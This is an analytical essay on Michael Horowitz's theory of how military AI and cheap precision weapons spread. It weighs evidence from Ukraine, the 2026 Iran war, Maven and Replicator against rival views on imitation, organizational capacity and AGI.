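Horowitz assigned no probability to either scenario. His main claims are conditional, so they can be shown wrong even if nobody yet knows which scenario is closer to the truth. For example, if one military built an important capability on commercial AI and kept its lead for a decade, even though rivals with similar technology industries and flexible militaries tried hard to copy it, that would be evidence against the claim that commercial technology spreads quickly. If several countries soon reproduced a secret battle-management system without stealing it, that would be evidence against the claim about military-only research. If an old, dominant military with a narrow idea of its job adopted a disruptive use of AI before its more flexible rivals did, that would weaken the organizational part of the theory.

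These tests risk the same circularity as the theory's older cases, so someone has to classify the technology and rate the militaries before the outcome is known. Most military AI will mix commercial and specialized parts, and it would be easy to call a system commercial after watching it spread. Horowitz wrote about the X-47B after the Navy had chosen the tanker, so that case could only illustrate his argument. Maven was still new when he judged that it would be easy to adopt, which makes that judgment closer to a prediction.

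Horowitz's focus on narrow AI is also dated. According to a February 2026 paper from OpenAI, the boundary between narrow and general systems is blurring as more general functions replace specialized ones. This affects his two scenarios because his best example of military-only AI was battle-management software. If general commercial models become good at planning and coordination, developing such software may no longer require separate military research, and the dual-use scenario would cover much more of warfare than he could assume in 2018.

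### From two scenarios to two kinds of use

By 2020, Horowitz was leaning toward diffusion. *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power* treated the two possibilities as kinds of military AI that would exist side by side. He expected most uses to adapt commercial algorithms, as Maven did, so countries with substantial militaries and information economies could copy them fairly quickly. Specialized uses, such as software to help commanders manage a complex battle, would be less common but could produce much longer leads. This version is easier to test than the 2018 one because Horowitz specified which kind of use should be more common and gave examples of both.

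He gave several reasons for expecting AI to spread. The relative cost of computing power was finally falling, and universities were training more AI researchers. Just knowing that an algorithm for a task exists can also help a competitor build its own. He doubted that China's huge stores of population data would help it much in war, since military algorithms need data about military operations, and the United States has decades of such data.

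Horowitz did not think equal access to AI would mean equal power. He described the United States as "both a role model and a target," and argued that bureaucratic politics would leave some militaries better able than others to use the same technology. He also expected most military AI to work far from the battlefield, in areas such as logistics and personnel.

### Precise mass

Horowitz now argues that war has entered an era of "precise mass," in which militaries use large numbers of cheap, increasingly autonomous and highly accurate weapons. He advocates for precise mass as well as studying it. As a Pentagon official from 2022 to 2024, he helped make American policy on such weapons, and he says he argued for ten times the funding for Replicator, a programme to field thousands of them.

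His explanation follows the theory closely. Horowitz and Schwartz (2024) argue in *Stealth and Scale* that precise long-range attack once required expensive satellites, aircraft and missiles, as well as highly trained people and suitable doctrine. Few countries had the money and organizational capital for all of this. In their data on eight types of military technology, the United States has kept a large lead in quality since at least the late 1980s. But better commercial manufacturing, wider knowledge of precision guidance and advances in autonomy have put a basic form of precise long-range attack within reach of much weaker states and even some armed groups.

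Ukraine is the main evidence. In late 2024, its economy ranked only 57th in the world, but the country could produce four million drones a year and was reportedly losing ten thousand a month. Horowitz and Schwartz note that the United States made about 300,000 military aircraft in all of the Second World War. The comparison conveys the scale, but many of Ukraine's drones are small and disposable, so it is better evidence of how cheap drones are than of Ukraine's air power.

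Russia attacks Ukraine at long range with the Shahed-136, a cheap Iranian-designed drone that flies into its target and explodes. Horowitz and Kahn, in *First Ukraine, Now Iran*, put its price at $20,000 to $50,000 and its range at up to 2,000 kilometres. An advanced Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million. Defenders often shoot down most of the drones, but the attacks use up their interceptors, and some drones get through.

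Using more drones also seems to make these attacks more effective. The Marine Corps Association's *Exquisite and Insufficient* uses records of Russian attacks to show that Ukraine routinely shot down 80 to 100 percent of the drones in small attacks, and that the attacks became more effective as they grew. Better drones or shortages of interceptors could explain part of this change.

Quantity matters again in war, as Horowitz suggested in 2018 that it might, but for somewhat different reasons. At the time, he emphasized algorithms that could coordinate many machines at high speed. In *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast interview from autumn 2025, he said, "You don't need ChatGPT to launch precision weapons." He counts AI and autonomy among the causes of precise mass, along with cheap manufacturing and guidance technology that is about fifty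 years old. But the war in Ukraine is better evidence for his claim that cheap, commercially based weapons spread quickly than for his claims about AI. He thinks the effects of AI itself could be even larger.

Horowitz thinks expensive weapons are still useful despite the spread of cheap drones. Submarines and stealthy aircraft can survive if an enemy can't find them, so he wants the United States to combine a small number of these with many cheap systems. The US military has already copied Iran's Shahed drone. Horowitz and Kahn report that the US version, LUCAS, went through the Pentagon's purchasing system in eighteen months and was first used in combat in the 2026 war with Iran. The theory predicts that militaries will copy inexpensive hardware quickly, as the world's leading military did here.

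Reorganizing around such weapons has been harder. In spring 2026, about 3,500 American soldiers faced a force that included Ukrainian drone operators in an exercise in Germany, and the Ukrainians outperformed them. The US Army later decided to end the special assignment of a battalion that had been tasked with learning from the war and speeding up the use of drones. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the U.S. Army Backing Off on Drones?*, published in September 2026, Horowitz cautioned that this might reflect a new commander's preferences and a shift away from Europe more than a loss of interest in drones. He also noted that the administration had requested around $55 billion for autonomous warfare in the 2027 budget.

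In the same article, he argues that Ukraine is "out-adopting" Russia, with repair networks, command arrangements suited to cheap drones, and software updates every six weeks. This fits his view that adoption matters more than invention. But Ukraine is fighting for its survival against a much larger enemy, which gives it a stronger reason to change. As with suicide bombing, it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from a greater ability to adopt and how much from a greater need.

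## Rival views of AI and the evidence so far

Horowitz expects most military uses of AI to spread quickly and the militaries that reorganize best to gain the most from them. Scholars who study how countries build weapons doubt that rivals can copy advanced technology so easily. Others accept that AI will spread but think the civilian economy matters more than military organization. Some people in the AI industry think a sufficiently advanced system could give one country a decisive lead before anyone else caught up.

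### Can rivals copy a lead?

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, count Horowitz among the many scholars who assume that military hardware is easy to copy. They argue that this was true before the First World War but no longer is. An imitator has to obtain foreign knowledge and have laboratories, factories and engineers good enough to use it. Rising complexity has made both harder. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s, and the F-35 fighter runs on 5.6 million lines of code. Engineers learn to make all of this work together through years of testing. Much of what they learn is tacit, meaning they can't fully write it down, so a spy who steals the blueprints doesn't get it.

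They compare Germany's effort to match the British battleship HMS *Dreadnought* with China's effort to copy the American F-22 stealth fighter. Germany succeeded within three to five years, even though its navy had ignored early intelligence about the ship and obstructed German research on turbines. China had far more help. Its hackers took about fifty terabytes of data that included designs of US stealth aircraft, it obtained a stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia, and it spent some $22 billion on developing engines between 2010 and 2015. Yet as of 2019, after more than twenty years of work, its J-20 still had weak engines and features that made it easier to detect. Some of the evidence came from anonymous sources.

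The J-20 doesn't contradict what Horowitz wrote about AI, since he used stealth as his extreme example of slow diffusion. But Gilli and Gilli do show that his theory, which focuses on money and a military's ability to change, omits experience in building weapons. Japan was rich, technologically advanced and had decades of American cooperation, yet its F-2 fighter was no better than the American F-16C it was based on and cost at least twice as much. Gilli and Gilli expected military AI to follow the same pattern, because countries would need many kinds of expertise and much trial and error to build it into weapons.

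They had already applied this reasoning to drones. *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare* (2016) found that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt surveillance drones, uncrewed combat aircraft, and loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target and then crash into it. The article concluded that fears about the spread of drone warfare were greatly exaggerated.

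That conclusion now looks weak for loitering munitions. Steckler reports that the company behind LUCAS, the American copy of Iran's Shahed, may have as few as fifteen employees and won a contract of only $30 million. Producing drones in huge numbers is harder, so a rival that quickly copies a cheap drone may still lack the industry to make millions of them. The United States depends on China for batteries and rare earth minerals, and one manufacturer told CNN that building drones in America is "literally 100 times more expensive" because weapons can't contain Chinese components.

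Scharre (2026), an American defence analyst, thinks affordable drones and AI are now narrowing the military gap between the United States and its adversaries. He calls the war with Iran America's first experience of an era in which it won't have the kind of lead it once had in stealth and precision weapons. The war is better evidence for his claim about drones than for his claim about AI, because the best-documented use of AI in it was American.

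The stronger evidence that AI spreads quickly is that anyone who can use a model can also learn from its answers. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, describes distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher." The student picks up much of the teacher's behaviour with less data and computing power than the teacher needed, and the developers never have to break into the company that made the teacher.

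Elbaum cites a 2023 Stanford project that produced a capable student model for $600, compared with $82,000 to train Meta's Llama. The comparison exaggerates the saving, because the Stanford team started from a Llama model that Meta had already trained. But the gap between the best American and Chinese models has clearly narrowed. On one public leaderboard, it fell from 17 percent in 2023 to the 2.7 percent reported in Stanford's 2026 *AI Index*. Elbaum considers distillation a major cause.

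Rivals often don't need to distil a model, because developers of open-weight models, including several leading Chinese companies, publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, run and modify. The Modern War Institute article puts these models about three months behind the best ones and says that leading capabilities reach consumer-grade computers within a year. It contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. The physics has been in textbooks for decades, but few countries have built a bomb because governments can deny others the materials.

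All this resembles Horowitz's dual-use scenario. Elbaum wants the Pentagon to arrange a period of exclusive access to breakthrough models before companies release them, which would briefly make a commercial technology military-only.

A country that downloads a model still has to build a working military system around it, which the American military has found difficult. Kane and Chaudhry report that certifying a system as secure enough for a government network can take 12 to 18 months, while developers update their models every few months. The Pentagon often can't train AI on data from its own operations because its contracts don't secure the rights. In the most recent public test results, from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Small drones can carry only small computers, and Steckler reports that the best object-detection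 models for such computers perform roughly 30 percent worse than laboratory versions.

The Modern War Institute article also argues that the skill of adapting a general model to a military task is tacit and specific to an organization. Gilli and Gilli make a very similar point about aircraft engineers. Rivals may therefore copy a model in months but take years to copy the system that uses it. No public evidence shows how long it would take to reproduce a system like Maven, and chatbot leaderboards don't measure this.

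### Is organization the bottleneck?

Steckler builds on Horowitz's theory. He identifies eight kinds of barriers to AI in the US military: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, testing, integration into units, and human oversight. Several of these have little to do with organizational capital, so even a very flexible military would face some of them.

His most detailed case is the Army's attempt to team drones with Apache attack helicopters. A task force tried this in Iraq in 2006, and the retired colonel who commanded the brigade said mission success rose from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent. From 2014, the Army paired Apaches with the Shadow, an ageing surveillance drone, mainly to help the pilots see more. The Shadow took too long to launch and couldn't fly in weather that the Apache could handle, and busy pilots had little attention to spare for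 it. Some units left their Shadows behind when they went to war. In 2021 the Army named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the idea, and it kept the programme going until 2025.

In Horowitz's terms, the Army treated the drone as a sustaining innovation, much as the Royal Navy had used carrier aircraft to spot for battleships. In 2016, the general in charge of the Army's aviation centre warned that too many drones would "start taking away from manned platforms." But the Shadow was also the wrong aircraft for this job, and infantry units had valued it for surveillance. Rigidity better explains why the Army took so long to give up the pairing than why the pairing failed.

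Replicator, the drone programme that Horowitz wanted to expand, is a clearer case of organizational trouble. By its deadline of August 2025, it had delivered only hundreds of the thousands of systems promised. Most were Switchblades, which cost around $100,000 each and had performed poorly in Ukraine. Two officials who worked on the programme told Steckler that bureaucracy was a key reason. The armed services chose the aircraft by committee and used their existing contracting methods. The drones also arrived without new doctrine. American industry's limited capacity also contributed, but more money alone probably wouldn't have fixed the programme.

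The 2026 war with Iran shows that the US military can adopt AI quickly when AI speeds up work the military already does. Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline* recounts that Maven's original video-analysis tool had gone from training to live use in under a year, with senior sponsors and its own funding. Steckler cites an American intelligence official who said that image recognition raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war.

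Steckler concludes that this speed brought no strategic success and didn't fundamentally change how America fights. The second conclusion fits Horowitz's view of Maven as a sustaining innovation. The lack of strategic success is weaker evidence about AI, since a country can hit targets efficiently and still want something that bombing can't achieve.

Faster targeting can also magnify an organization's existing faults. During the war, an American strike on an Iranian school killed 156 people, 120 of them children. Kane and Chaudhry say the evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases rather than a specific AI error.

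The Pentagon has tried to speed up adoption by removing rules. In January 2026, it called for adopting leading models within 30 days of their release and created a board that could waive many internal requirements. It then missed its July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects. Kane and Chaudhry argue that waivers can't make up for shortages of engineers, computing power, usable data and testing staff. They add that rushed testing can slow adoption, because troops bypass systems they don't trust. A defence official told Steckler that during fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024, one American warship captain put off an AI software update out of uncertainty about using it in combat. Horowitz's measures mostly track how willing and free an organization is to change, but a military also needs people who can tell whether a new system works.

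In some tasks, AI may reduce the organizational change that a weapon requires. In *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Schneider interviewed Horowitz and Shashank Joshi, the defence editor of *The Economist*. Joshi said that average Ukrainian pilots of small attack drones hit their targets perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the time and elite pilots up to 75 percent. With AI steering the final stretch, the rate passed 80 percent after about half an hour of training. If software can replace skill like this, an innovation's organizational demands can fall over time, as the cost of nuclear weapons did. But Ukraine still trained more than 50,000 drone operators in 2025, so the reduction has been limited so far.

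War can also change what an organization can do. Steckler expects a total war against an equal opponent to lower most of his eight barriers. Congress would release money, officials would shorten reviews, and officers would give up familiar methods once the harm of keeping them became obvious. Ukraine's leaders at first resisted small piloted drones but gave in to demand from the front. Ukraine also cut its approval time for uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks.

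This supports the critics who say Horowitz underrates motive, because a military's capacity in peacetime may reveal little about what it can do when its country's survival is at stake. Smaller wars don't seem to have the same effect. American troops in Iraq waited years for vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs, despite urgent requests. Even a total war wouldn't quickly produce substitutes for Chinese batteries and minerals, and in a short war each side would have to fight with whatever it had already adopted.

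Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, think that theories of military innovation pay too much attention to narrow developments such as carriers and nuclear weapons. They think the most profound changes come from general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. They conclude from the history of electricity that these technologies affect militaries broadly but slowly, largely by making civilian industry more productive. A leading military with close ties to a strong industrial base can therefore keep or even extend its lead, although the technology is open to everyone. Ding similarly told Wang (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, that the countries that led past industrial revolutions were those that spread such technologies throughout their economies, and not necessarily those that monopolized the inventions.

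Horowitz also compares AI to electricity, which creates some difficulty for his theory. It is hard to name a demonstration point for electricity like Hiroshima for nuclear weapons. If AI resembles electricity, researchers may have no obvious date from which to count adopters, and a country's supply of civilian engineers may matter more than how rigid its army is. Horowitz accepts part of this. He told Schneider that AI will affect national power both directly and indirectly, through economic growth. A few years of military use can't test a claim about what happens over decades. AI may also spread faster than electricity did, because downloading software is much easier than wiring a factory.

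### Does the argument survive general AI?

Horowitz's 2018 argument focused on narrow AI. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that can do a wide range of tasks at least as well as a person, and superintelligence means one that far exceeds human ability. Schneider describes AI executives such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei as treating AGI like the Manhattan Project, a breakthrough that would permanently change war.

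Those who expect AGI to give one country a decisive lead think it would act like an almost unlimited supply of brilliant researchers. A country that had it a few months early could use it to improve its AI further, design new weapons and find weaknesses in its enemies' defences. Its lead might grow while rivals were still copying the previous version, so a three-month gap between models would no longer be reassuring.

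This possibility also threatens the organizational half of Horowitz's theory. If AI can already replace some of a drone pilot's training, a much more capable system might write doctrine, plan logistics and redesign training for a military that has never managed to reform itself. A country could then acquire some of its organizational capital along with the software.

Horowitz replied to Schneider that AGI may not arrive at a single moment or bring a sudden jump in ability. AI could keep improving without crossing any clear threshold, especially since people tend to stop calling something AI once it works. He also argued that a technical breakthrough does not guarantee that a government will adopt it, as the history of military innovation shows. He worries that American companies will make the breakthroughs while their government is slow to adopt them, and that China might make them later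 but adopt them faster.

He also doubts that one country would attack another to stop it from reaching AGI. The attacker would have to believe that AGI was a finish line and that coming second was worthless, and it would need to know exactly what to hit and when. A government unsure of any of this would probably try to catch up rather than start a war with a nuclear power.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection Horowitz co-edited, presents differing views of the danger. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it believed a rival was about to neutralize its nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon thinks AGI is unlikely to make that possible, because nobody could test a disarming attack under real conditions and the defender could use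 decoys, randomize its behaviour and disconnect important computers from outside networks. In his view, even a country with an enormous lead in AI couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so a mistaken fear of a decisive lead could still cause a war.

Fearon's argument is the more secure of the two answers to the superintelligence case, because it would hold even if militaries adopted AI instantly. But it applies only to countries with nuclear weapons or a reliable nuclear ally. For other countries, much depends on whether Horowitz is right that adoption will remain slow and difficult.

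Militaries already use general-purpose models such as Claude, and in May 2026 the Pentagon went from one to eight authorized suppliers of leading models for its most highly classified networks, according to Kane and Chaudhry. The results so far fit Horowitz's expectations, since Claude greatly sped up one existing process while poor data and weak testing still caused problems. But people still design and run the organizations that use these models. The superintelligence objection would gain much more support if a military with a long record of failed reforms suddenly reorganized itself well, with AI doing most of the planning.
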